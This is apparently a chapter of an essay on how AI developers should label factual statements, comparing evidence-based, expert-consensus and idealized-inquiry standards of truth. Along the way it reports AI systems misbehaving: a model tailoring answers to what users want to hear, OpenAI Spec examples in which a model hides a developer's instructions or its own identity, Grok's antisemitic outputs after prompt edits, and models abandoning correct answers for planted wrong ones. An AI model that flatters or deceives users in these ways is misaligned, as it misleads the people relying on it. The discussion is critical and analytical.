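A permissivist developer could give full marks for any report between 0.31 and 0.8. The model could then choose within that range for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as what each user would like to hear. The developer can prevent this by adding a rule like OpenAI's, which requires that the factual content of an answer not change with how the user phrases the question. Under both rules, the model could hold any defensible view, provided it gives everyone the same one.

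The caveat rule of Evans and colleagues works under either theory. They describe people who disagree about the minimum wage without making obvious errors. A permissivist can take this to mean that there are no errors, and a defender of uniqueness that the errors are hard to find.

### Whose evidence counts

The hat-selling system also illustrates the choice of whose evidence to use. Suppose the system has read only the company's marketing text, which describes the hats as blocking ultraviolet light. The public has no test results, but the company has an unpublished laboratory report showing that the hats block only UVB. If the system repeats the marketing claim, its statement is well supported by its own evidence, unsupported by the public's, and false according to the company's. Public evidence is the easiest for outsiders to check, and the benchmark TruthfulQA relies on it, but a standard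 based on it would leave out what the company knows.

Evans and colleagues would have evaluators use all the evidence they can find to decide whether a claim is likely to be false. To decide whether it was negligent, evaluators would consider what the system could easily have accessed and what its developer or owner should reasonably have given it. If the developer or owner failed to provide that evidence, they would be held responsible as if the system had "knowingly" made the false statement. So the hat company could not protect itself by keeping the laboratory report from its chatbot.

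This division also makes sense for training. It might seem unfair to grade a model against evidence it couldn't see, but on average this does no harm to its credences. If $K^+$ is a fuller body of evidence that includes $K$, the laws of probability imply that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(S \mid K^+) \mid K\big] = P(S \mid K).$$

On average, labels based on fuller evidence equal the probability supported by the model's evidence. A model that sees only $K$ and is graded by a proper scoring rule therefore still does best to report $P(S \mid K)$. This holds only if the developer doesn't select questions by how the fuller evidence turned out. For example, if evaluators look up extra evidence only after someone complains, the labels will overrepresent claims that proved false, and the model will learn to assign probabilities that are too low.

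Giving a model access to evidence doesn't ensure that it weighs the evidence well. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein (2024) collected controversial questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with real web pages that argue for opposite answers. They then changed features of the pages to see which affected the models' answers. A page's relevance to the question mattered most. The models largely ignored features that people consider important, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

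In *ClashEval*, another study from 2024, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou tested how models respond when a document contradicts their correct answer. They used more than 1,200 questions in six domains and inserted wrong answers into the reference documents. The models switched from their own correct answer to the wrong one more than 60% of the time. They switched less often when the inserted answer was wildly implausible and more often when their confidence in their original answer was low. The models were therefore weighing the evidence to some extent, but they relied far too much on the document.

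The models in both studies are now several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The studies do show why an evaluator can't assume that a system relied on the right document just because it had it. A system may have both good and bad evidence and follow whichever page repeats the user's words most closely.

### Misleading evidence and expired labels

Strong evidence can support a false claim. Suppose a respected journal publishes a trial with faked data showing that an ineffective drug works, and nobody yet suspects the fraud. Under the evidence standard, a model that reports the drug as effective deserves full marks, and a model that says otherwise for no particular reason deserves a penalty, even though it is right. This follows from the standard's purpose, which is to reward good use of evidence rather than luck. But the standard also gives anyone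 who can plant convincing evidence some control over the labels.

Evans and colleagues deal with this by asking who was at fault. If a system had good reason to trust a source that misled it, its false statement was not negligent and nobody should penalize it. Otherwise, relying on the source was itself a failure. If the misleading source was another AI system, that system may have been the negligent one. If the developer or the person instructing the system supplied the misleading information, they are to blame. These rules determine who is responsible, but they don't correct the false belief that the system passes on in the meantime.

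Labels under this standard also go out of date. For the unit distance conjecture, the right label was "not settled, leaning true" in April 2026 and "false" in June. An answer key written in April and still used in June would have penalized a model that gave the up-to-date answer. Every label therefore needs a date, and ideally a record of the evidence behind it, so that people can tell when a new result affects it.

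However, the newest figure is not always the best supported. In an example in OpenAI's Spec about the population of Paraguay, the model should search the web and report an estimate of 6,972,807 for January 2025, based on United Nations data. The Spec treats answering with the 2022 census figure of 6,109,644 as a violation because that knowledge is "likely out of date". But the estimate is 14% higher than the census, far more than a country's population normally grows in two or three years, so the census's age explains little of the gap. The two sources probably differ on how many people lived in Paraguay even in 2022, and a careful answer would mention both.

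### The written rules

AI companies and the US government have published rules on how a model should answer factual questions. The companies' rules include OpenAI's Spec, the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, and the instructions Elon Musk's company xAI gives its chatbot Grok. The government's rules are in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025. All four rely on evidence to some degree, but they differ on how much to trust experts and officials.

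| Rules | Basis for a factual answer | Deference to experts and officials | Standard implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec | Reliable sources and the strongest scientific support | Moderate; how widely people accept a view also counts | Evidence, with some consensus |
| Anthropic, constitution | Evidence and sound reasoning | Low; Claude may depart from official positions | Evidence |
| xAI, instructions of July 2025 | Substantiated claims | Very low; Grok should assume that media viewpoints are biased | Evidence, with some sources marked down |
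| White House, executive order | Historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | None in the wording, but agencies decide what to buy | The facts, then evidence where information is incomplete |

OpenAI's Model Spec mixes two criteria on questions with several sides. The model should give views attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". These criteria conflict when a view is popular but poorly supported, and OpenAI doesn't specify which should take priority. On the minimum wage, a model could follow the rule by presenting the strongest arguments on each side without indicating how strong the evidence is overall. The Spec does rule out false neutrality and excessive qualification on questions with no valid opposing view.

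Objectivity and the rule against lying are also only defaults in the Spec, which developers and users can explicitly override. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the user may never learn of the instruction. In another, a company wants to hide that its chatbot runs on GPT-4, and the approved reply to a user who asks is "I'm not sure". A developer who gives such instructions replaces the evidence standard with their own wishes, although OpenAI warns that misleading people with a model's output may violate its usage policies.

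OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover. The company reorganized the Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. That is closer to what Evans and colleagues call honesty than to what they call truthfulness.

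OpenAI's revised Model Spec keeps the objective default. Newsroom America reports that users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a wish from what it thinks they want to hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

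Anthropic takes a clearer position on official bodies. Under its constitution, Claude should hold calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even if this is sometimes in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Claude should also avoid expressing more or less confidence than it has. It should be balanced where informed people disagree because the evidence is ambiguous, but generally speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Official bodies have sometimes been wrong, and a model that follows this rule well could avoid repeating their errors. But the rule depends heavily on the model's ability to weigh sources. When a model disagrees with a health agency, the user can't easily tell whether the agency's case has a real weakness or the model has given too much credit to a bad web page.

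xAI went further in 2025, and its experience shows how sensitive such judgments can be to a few words. In the spring, its instructions warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In early July, as Fortune (2025) reports, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as long as it could substantiate them. Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and making antisemitic remarks, and xAI apologized and temporarily withdrew the instructions. On July 9 Musk replaced the model with Grok 4, which he said would be "maximally truth-seeking", according to PolitiFact.

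The requirement to substantiate claims should have ruled out the worst of these statements, but it didn't. Another instruction may have contributed. xAI later blamed a line that told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not fear offending people. Willison, a programmer who follows such changes, did not find that line in the history of xAI's published prompts, so outsiders who read those prompts could not be sure which rules Grok was following.

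A smaller change that month is more relevant to the question of evidence. On July 8 Grok answered that the number of genders was "potentially infinite". On July 11 xAI told it not to blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media, and the same day Grok called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two, according to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* analysis. New evidence from those three days can't explain the reversal. The newspaper compared Grok's answers to 41 political questions over time and found that instructions such as the one to be politically incorrect moved the answers to the right, especially on government and economics. A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers. A permissivist might accept either answer about gender as a reasonable reading of the evidence, but would still object to a system that switches between them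 whenever its owner edits a prompt.

The executive order requires federal agencies to buy only models built according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the first, a model must be truthful when a user asks for factual information or analysis, and must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", as quoted in Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). This is close to the caveat rule of Evans and colleagues, but the order leaves open which sources models should trust and who decides which information is reliable.

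The implementing memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats the truth-seeking principle but leaves that question to the agencies. Vought issued it as director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. GovExec (2025) reports that agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their internal rules. MeriTalk notes that they must also give employees a way to report models that fall short. Axios found that the memo reads more like guidance for high-risk contracts than like the politically charged order. The memo doesn't bind national security systems, though it encourages compliance.

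The arrangement makes officials the judges of whether a model is truthful, even though the principle doesn't mention deferring to them. Evans and colleagues warn that institutions are especially hard to design for questions on which powerful interests want a particular verdict. Some of these questions are ambiguous, like the minimum wage, while on others, such as evolution versus intelligent design, the evidence is clear. A rule about uncertainty protects a model on ambiguous questions, but on clear ones an official who wants a particular verdict could use it to demand caveats that the evidence doesn't justify.

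According to CDO Magazine, vendors can show compliance by providing training summaries, evaluation scores and channels for user feedback, and agencies should not ask for sensitive technical data such as a model's weights. On a contested question, a vendor and an agency could both accept a high score as proof of truth-seeking without asking whether the answer key was based on the evidence or on expert opinion.

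## Judging statements by what experts agree on

Under the consensus standard, a developer labels a statement by whether the relevant experts agree on it. To label a claim about vaccine safety, for example, a labeller only has to find out what vaccine researchers think, which takes less training and time than weighing the studies. A labeller who knows little about vaccines will also usually get better labels this way than by reading the studies. But the labels will repeat any mistake that the experts share.

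### Agreement as truth and agreement as evidence

A developer could use this standard because expert agreement is good evidence that a statement is true. A more ambitious reason is the consensus theory of truth, according to which agreement makes a statement true.

In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) defend the consensus theory for text-only language models. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains a sentence's meaning by the inferences people draw to and from it, and who thinks speakers settle what is correct by holding each other to their commitments. They point out that a text-only model has access to the world only through what people write and how they rate its answers. If a developer replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably come to believe that.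 They conclude that the model's sentences are correct or incorrect only within the practice it shares with people, where a low rating serves as a reprimand.

This is a fair description of training, since the reward does follow the label. But its own example counts against it as a theory of truth. Apples would still be red after the developer changed the text, and we would naturally say the model had learned a falsehood. Arai and Tsugawa also write that people can easily distort the truths a model receives, which makes sense only if the feedback doesn't decide what is true. Their premise is also too narrow, because a text-only model can get its reward from a proof checker or the outcome of an election, and neither depends on what anyone prefers.

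The theory also has odd consequences when experts change their minds. Miller (2013), in *When is Consensus Knowledge Based?*, recounts that for about thirty years from the mid-1950s, scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. In 1984 Barry Marshall tried to prove them wrong by infecting himself with a bacterium and curing himself with antibiotics, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery. If agreement made claims true, Marshall's claim would have been false when he made it and become true as his colleagues accepted it. Most philosophers who connect truth with agreement avoid this problem by requiring agreement under ideal conditions rather than among today's experts.

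Developers can train an AI to match expert consensus without accepting the consensus theory. Someone who trains a medical chatbot to match what doctors agree on is assuming that doctors are usually right about medicine. How reliable that assumption is depends on how the doctors came to agree and how their agreement was measured.

### Making a consensus label

To make a consensus label, somebody has to choose the experts, ask them, combine their answers and set a threshold for agreement. A survey by Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, shows how much each choice matters. In June 2023 they emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries and asked whether they agreed that science had put the viral cause of Covid-19 "beyond reasonable doubt". Of the 6,807 who replied, 93.2% agreed or strongly agreed.

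The researchers chose a broad range of experts, including physicists and earth scientists. They argue that people have used the term "true expert" to shut out important voices, and that a small circle of specialists can become an echo chamber. The choice hardly mattered on this question because 93.5% of the physicists agreed, but it would matter more for a claim that only specialists have heard of.

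The wording mattered a great deal. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% agreed with the original statement, which used the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt". Vickers and colleagues asked again six months later, using a Spanish sentence saying that scientific evidence shows Covid-19 is caused by a virus, and 142 of 143 respondents agreed. The researchers suspect that "beyond reasonable doubt" reads awkwardly in Argentina, and that an invitation from a philosopher made people think about philosophical subtleties. According to Coda Story, Vickers had asked scientists in an earlier trial at Durham University whether colours exist in the external world. He expected a consensus, but the scientists debated what the question meant.

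The measured level of agreement also depends on who replies. Agreement was 95.2% after the first 4,505 replies and 93.2% after all 6,807, so only about 89% of the later respondents must have agreed. Two thirds of the people invited never replied, and nobody knows what they would have said.

The same replies can produce different scores, depending on whether neutral answers are counted and whether "strongly agree" gets more weight than "agree". Vickers and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct score. They prefer to use the result for an obvious truth, about 93%, as a baseline for solid consensus with this method and this kind of wording.

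Medical panels often set a threshold for consensus in advance. In *Prevention and Treatment of Surgical Site Infections in Orthopaedic Surgery*, an Italian panel counted a vote of 7 or more on a nine-point scale as agreement and approved a statement when 80% of members agreed. All twelve statements passed after two rounds of anonymous voting, with changes to the text allowed between rounds. The panel in *Treatment of pediatric flatfoot* required 75%, and warned against taking "no consensus" on a procedure to mean that doctors should avoid it. A labeller who marked a statement false because the panel reached no consensus on it would make the same mistake.

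Any sharp threshold also makes the label depend partly on luck. Suppose each of 100 experts independently has a 95% chance of accepting a well-established claim. All 100 will accept it less than 1% of the time, and at least 95 will accept it only about 62% of the time. In April 2026, the label for the unit distance conjecture was "true" or "not settled" depending on the threshold chosen.

### Weighting the better judges

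The simplest way to combine experts' answers is to take the majority. If some experts are much better than others, it makes sense to give them more weight, but a developer without an answer key can't check which ones are better. The cultural consensus model, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s to study shared beliefs, estimates how good each expert is from how often they agree with the others.

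In a simple version for yes-or-no questions, judge $i$ knows the answer with probability $D_i$ and otherwise tosses a coin. Two judges who both know the answer always agree, and in all other cases they agree half the time. The share of questions on which they match is therefore

$$M_{ij} = D_iD_j + \tfrac12(1-D_iD_j), \quad\text{so}\quad D_iD_j = 2M_{ij}-1.$$

Suppose judges 1 and 2 match on 86% of questions, 1 and 3 on 59%, and 2 and 3 on 58%. The products $D_1D_2$, $D_1D_3$ and $D_2D_3$ are then 0.72, 0.18 and 0.16, so $D_1^2 = 0.72\times0.18/0.16 = 0.81$. This gives $D_1 = 0.9$, $D_2 = 0.8$ and $D_3 = 0.2$, which means the judges are right 95%, 90% and 60% of the time. Each judge's best weight is the logarithm of their odds of being right, or about 2.9, 2.2 and 0.4. When the first judge disagrees with the other two, the model's answer matches the first judge's, because 2.9 is greater than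 the others' combined weight of 2.6.

The method needs judges who answer independently, on questions of similar difficulty that have a single shared set of answers. If judge 3 copies judge 2, those two match on every question, and each matches judge 1 on 86%. Because the same calculation treats their agreement as evidence of knowledge, it rates judges 2 and 3 as perfect and lowers $D_1$ to 0.72, although judge 1 is still the best of the three.

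### What a majority is worth

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of judges vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ approaches 1 as the group grows. With 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If $p$ is below one half, $P_n$ approaches 0. If each judge is right 40% of the time, as might happen when a question leads many people to the same mistake, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

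Real experts are never fully independent, because they read the same papers and trained with the same people. If the correlation between any two judges' chances of being right is $\rho$, the share of correct votes varies as much as it would for a smaller group of independent judges, of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.1, the 101 judges count as roughly 9 independent judges ($101/11$). A majority of 9 such judges is right about 73% of the time. Adding more judges barely helps, since $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is 10.

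This is an approximation, because the correlation alone doesn't determine how often the majority is right. If the correlation arises because some questions are harder for everyone, the true figure can be close to 73%. If instead all the judges copy a single colleague on one question in ten and vote independently on the rest, the correlation is still 0.1, but the majority is right about 94% of the time. Developers who want to know how reliable a consensus is therefore need to know why the experts' judgments are correlated.

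### When agreement deserves trust

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence a novice could use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts side with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He was wary of relying on the number of supporters, because a guru's view is no more credible for having a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes.

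Goldman supported this with Bayes' rule. Let $H$ be the claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ be the facts that two experts believe it. How strongly their agreement favours $H$ is

$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\neg H)}.$$

Suppose the first expert believes the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The expert's belief is then four times as likely if the claim is true, which raises a novice's credence from 50% to 80%. Agreement from a second expert who is just as good and fully independent multiplies the odds by 4 again, raising the credence to 94%. Agreement from a follower who would believe the first expert whether or not the claim is true leaves the credence at 80%. Even someone who follows the first expert only 40% of the time adds nothing if they are just as likely to do so when the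 expert is wrong.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's underlying principle is not true in general and that his formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. The guru example calls for caution at least in practice, because people who choose their guru carefully, and would leave one who made obvious mistakes, provide some evidence about the guru by staying. In Goldman's terms they are not mere followers, and the second fraction is above 1. The formula shows a labeller what to look for, but rarely how large the fraction is.

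Miller has a different worry about independence. Experts who argue with each other and divide up the work depend on each other heavily, and usually reach better conclusions because of it. Miller therefore asks what best explains the agreement. Shared knowledge is one explanation, but luck, pressure and common interests are others, and three conditions help to rule them out:

- *Social calibration.* The experts mean the same thing by the claim and share basic standards of evidence. The document that came out of the UN population conference in Cairo in 1994 may have failed here, since it left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to different readings.
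- *Apparent consilience of evidence.* Different kinds of evidence all seem to support the claim, and the experts aren't ignoring or suppressing evidence that seems to contradict it.
- *Social diversity.* The people who agree differ in background, interests and funding. If every study that cleared passive smoking turned out to have tobacco money behind it, their agreement would lose its force, however varied the methods.

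Goldman cites data that give the last condition some support. In 1999 Friedberg and colleagues looked at published reports on new cancer drugs and found that 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors.

The ulcer consensus shows why agreement among a large and varied group isn't enough. Miller lists several unrelated factors that all happened to help it last so long. A prominent scientist had seemingly refuted the bacterial theory in 1954, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took for years than they would have from a short course of antibiotics. The consensus fails Miller's second condition because the field dismissed existing evidence for bacteria. But someone labelling statements in 1975 would have needed to know the field well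 to notice this.

Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, offers a test that an outsider can apply without looking at the evidence: a claim is safe for good if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it would call the claim a scientific fact. Vickers contends that no claim meeting these criteria has ever been overturned. The community must be international because scientific opinion can differ between countries. From the 1930s to the 1950s, for example, geologists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift, while those in South Africa were more open to it.

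It is hard to check this record, because almost nobody polled scientists before recent decades. Historians have to estimate whether 95% of a past community would have called a claim a fact, and they already know whether the claim held up. Survey results are also hard to interpret. The viral cause of Covid-19 is about as secure as any finding in science, yet only 93.2% agreed with it in the later survey. This doesn't refute Vickers's test, because the survey asked a slightly different question and many respondents were outside the relevant fields. But it suggests that a developer who applied a 95% cutoff to raw survey results would label some established facts "not settled". That is the safer direction for an error. For a training set, the test may be most useful for picking out claims to label "true" with great confidence, though it gives no label for the many claims below the cutoff.

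### The case of airborne Covid-19

On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on Twitter, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly through droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech, which fall to the ground quickly, and told people to keep their distance and wash their hands. On July 6, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton, who study how particles and infections move through air, published an open letter supported by 239 scientists. They asked health authorities to recognize that people could catch the virus from the air in a room and to recommend better ventilation.

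Three days later the WHO conceded that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated indoor spaces. In April 2021 it changed its public guidance to say that the virus could spread through particles that hang in the air, and in December 2021 it began to call this "airborne" spread.

A model that took its labels from the WHO in the spring of 2020 would have learned to tell people that COVID-19 was not airborne. The WHO's statement was an official position, not a measure of expert agreement. Infection-control specialists mostly focused on droplets, while many aerosol scientists thought airborne spread was likely. Nobody had polled either group. A fair consensus label in March would have been "not settled", and a labeller who consulted only one field could easily have missed the disagreement.

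The July letter was not a poll either. Vickers and colleagues warn against relying on lists of dissenters, because a thousand of the world's ten million scientists could sign a statement against evolution while 99.99% accepted it. They make an exception for lists signed by a few hundred highly relevant experts from a small field. The July letter is much closer to that exception, since many of its signatories worked on how particles travel indoors.

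Part of the disagreement was about words. The WHO had reserved "airborne" for diseases such as measles that spread in tiny particles over long distances, while the letter's signatories cared about anything people could inhale in a shared room. Miller's first condition was therefore not met. The WHO later worked with other health agencies on common terms, which it published in April 2024. But the disagreement also had practical consequences, because advice to keep a distance and wash hands doesn't lead people to open windows.

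Experts can also deliberately hide their disagreements in official statements. Miller describes a 1956 report on the effects of radiation that leading American geneticists wrote for the National Academy of Sciences. They disagreed considerably about safe doses but presented a united front, partly because they feared physicists would otherwise claim the subject and partly because they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty. A model trained on that report would have learned to express more confidence than the geneticists had.

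A poll is not always a better source than a committee. The philosopher James Ladyman told Coda Story that science is not "a flat structure where people vote", and that institutions normally ask a small committee to study a question and report. The committee reads the evidence and argues about it, while someone answering a ten-second survey may do neither. Developers could reasonably use both, as long as each label records whether it came from a committee, an agency or a survey.

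### How closely models follow a consensus

The WHO case is about holding too firmly to an official position. A more common worry about chatbots is that they abandon a sound consensus when a user seems to doubt it, and present settled science as one opinion among several. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this with 135,000 responses from three small open models on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Cheon kept each question the same but varied whether the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

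None of the models shifted to false balance when the user was sceptical. On climate change, Llama-3.1-8B used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen2.5-7B asserted it somewhat more but in a softer tone, and Mistral-7B hardly changed. Cheon then trained simple classifiers to tell from each model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or sceptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but at best 72% of the time for Mistral. Mistral's answers may therefore have hardly changed mainly because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt.

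Llama's firmness varied by topic. When a sceptical user repeated a myth about climate change, Llama's corrections grew stronger, but with myths about vaccines they grew slightly weaker. Over five turns of mounting pressure about the climate, Llama's statements of fact weakened while its corrections of myths grew stronger, a pattern that a test with single questions would have missed.

The changes in individual answers were small, however. When Cheon had a judge grade the answers from 0 to 3, almost all stayed near the top for fidelity to the consensus, and the differences appeared mainly in counts of particular phrases. The models are also old and small by current standards. All three topics have an overwhelming consensus, so a model could do well by always sounding sure. The experiment doesn't measure whether a model can express 70% agreement as 70% agreement, which is harder.

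Physicists still disagree about why some materials conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used language models to extract from a large body of papers which explanations the authors favoured and on what evidence. The models recovered a coherent picture, but not a single consensus. Support for each explanation differed between families of materials, and an early favourite gave way over time to several competing hypotheses. A label such as "experts agree on mechanism A" would therefore need to name the material and the year. The researchers caution that the extracted picture inherits the biases and gaps of the literature, and that widely cited claims aren't necessarily true.

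### When the experts are wrong or behind

Critics of the consensus standard can cite ulcers to show how slowly experts correct themselves, and the geneticists' report to show how dissent disappears from view. The pressure to agree was much worse in the Soviet Union, where biologists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of adaptation risked being sent to the Gulag. Biologists' apparent agreement with the theory was therefore no evidence that it was true. A developer can exclude a consensus reached under threat, but the influence of funding and reputation is harder to see.

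Training models on expert consensus could also make that consensus weaker evidence. If many experts consult models that repeat what experts already think, their opinions will become more alike for reasons unrelated to new evidence. In the jury example, raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 reduces the 101 judges from the equivalent of roughly 9 independent judges to about 3. Nobody has shown that this is happening on such a scale, but surveys of opinion alone wouldn't reveal it, because they would show only that agreement had increased.

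The case for this standard is that people and models often do worse when they judge for themselves. Collins, a sociologist of science, and several colleagues give an example in *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026). They asked language models about detecting a certain waveform with instruments like LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. Most answers blandly described how such detectors work, and some made bizarre suggestions that ignored what every insider knows, for example that nobody can turn a detector several kilometres long to face a source. The answers were fluent enough to pass for expertise. On a question like this, a model that deferred to people who work with the instrument would serve users better.

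Laypeople can also benefit from learning what experts think. Coda Story describes a study in the Czech Republic, where the public wrongly believed that only half of doctors trusted the Covid-19 vaccines. When researchers told people that 90% of 9,650 doctors trusted the vaccines, more people got vaccinated.

This defence weakens as AI improves. It depends on experts being better judges than the model, and in May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that most specialists probably believed. Until enough mathematicians had checked the proof and changed their minds, a strict consensus standard would have reduced the model's reward for saying the conjecture was false. A developer who wants models to make discoveries can't reward them only for agreeing with current experts.

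### Reporting a consensus without asserting it

A model can avoid much of this problem by reporting what experts think instead of asserting it. In April 2026, the statement "Most specialists expect the conjecture to hold" was probably true, even though the conjecture was false. Likewise, in March 2020 a model could truthfully have said that the WHO denied airborne spread, without denying it too.

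A developer can check a report of what experts believe against a survey, even when nobody can settle the underlying question. For example, the model could predict what share of economists will agree with a statement about the minimum wage, and the developer could grade the prediction with a proper scoring rule once the economists have answered. Such surveys may become easier to get. More than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part in the 2024–27 phase of C-SCOPE, the network that grew out of the Covid-19 survey.

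Listeners tend to hear a report of expert consensus as an endorsement of it. Someone who asks whether a mushroom is edible and hears that most mycologists consider it safe will probably eat it. If the model has strong evidence that the mycologists are wrong, its report is accurate but still badly misleads the user. Evans and colleagues proposed that a model should state the consensus whenever it disagrees with the experts. The mushroom case suggests that a model reporting a consensus should also say when it has good reason to doubt it.

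To train a model to report expert opinion accurately and still reward it for going beyond that opinion, a developer needs two labels for one answer. The developer grades "most specialists believe this" by what specialists believe, and "but this proof shows otherwise" by whether the proof is sound. A computer can supply the second label for a mathematical proof. If a model claims that nutrition scientists are wrong about salt, people have to supply that label, and they may well consult the same nutrition scientists.

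## Truth as the end point of inquiry

Today's nutrition scientists may be wrong about salt, but it is harder to see how people could still be wrong after running every useful experiment and hearing every good argument. The fourth truth standard, idealized inquiry, therefore counts a statement as true if people would accept it after investigating as far as they usefully could. Some philosophers go further and hold that this is all truth is. They need to explain what exactly they are idealizing and why we should expect investigators to agree.

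### From fated agreement to ideal conditions

Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher and scientist, gave the idea its classic form in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). He held that our concept of a thing is our concept of its practical effects. The only effect of real things, he argued, is to cause belief, so to explain reality he had to explain how true beliefs differ from false ones. He answered that the true opinion is the one "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and that the real is whatever this opinion is about. By "fated" he meant only that something is sure to happen.

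His main example is the speed of light. One person may measure it from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and a third with apparatus on the ground. Their first results may differ, but as each improves their method, the results move towards the same value.

Peirce meant agreement reached through investigation, not by clinging to a belief or taking it from an authority. He allowed that human perversity might make everyone accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the species lasts. The proposition would still be false, because some later species able to investigate would eventually reach a different opinion. This clearly improves on equating truth with what experts now think. When Barry Marshall blamed ulcers on a bacterium, his claim was already true on Peirce's account, because investigation was going to bear it out.

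The essay exists in two wordings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019) quotes the one in which followers of science are "fully persuaded" that investigation, pushed far enough, will answer every question to which they can apply it. In the other, they are "animated by a cheerful hope" that it will. The first wording makes a prediction, which a single question that stayed open forever would refute. People can keep the hope despite some disappointments, and it may be all they need to start investigating.

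Peirce later wrote more about what inquiry *would* show than about what it will show. In 1908 he described truth as the satisfaction that people would ultimately find if they pushed inquiry to its "ultimate and indefeasible issue". On this version, a statement can be true even if everybody loses interest in it tomorrow. The philosopher Cheryl Misak defends a similar reading. *Truth, Pragmatism, and Democracy* quotes her as saying that a true belief is one that would never be defeated "were inquiry pursued as far as it could fruitfully go". She thinks Peirce was explaining what we commit ourselves to when we call a belief true, namely that it will stand up to any further inquiry, rather than defining truth. This reading does not require a final theory of everything. Misak argues that if people could no longer improve on a belief, they would have no reason to withhold the word "true" from it.

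In a 1973 essay, Jürgen Habermas proposed that a statement is true if everyone who could join the discussion would agree to it under ideal conditions. Under these conditions, anyone able to contribute may do so, everyone has the same chance to make and question claims, and nobody feels any pressure except that of the better argument. This rules out the agreement of Soviet biologists under Lysenko and the united front that American geneticists put up in 1956.

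But a fair discussion cannot supply missing evidence. In 1975, doctors could have discussed ulcers as equals for years and still blamed stomach acid, unless one of them looked for the bacterium. A defender of Habermas can answer that participants may always reopen the question, so the agreement has to hold in later discussions too. That is right, but the account then depends on unlimited time and evidence, as Peirce's does. Habermas later concluded that even an agreement reached under ideal conditions could be mistaken, and he stopped explaining truth in terms of such agreement.

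### Putnam's ideal conditions and Wright's durable warrants

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam called truth an idealization of rational acceptability. He distinguished it from rational acceptability at a given time because it was probably reasonable to believe three thousand years ago that the earth was flat. If that had made the belief true, the earth would have to have changed shape since then.

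Putnam compared ideal conditions for judging a statement to frictionless surfaces in physics, which nobody can produce but engineers can approach. Many readers took him to mean a single perfect state of knowledge, good for judging everything. *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* (Wright, 2000) recounts how Putnam rejected this reading in 1990. Putnam wrote that to judge whether there is a chair in his study, he would need to be in the study, in decent light, with good eyesight and a clear head, but he would not need a finished physics.

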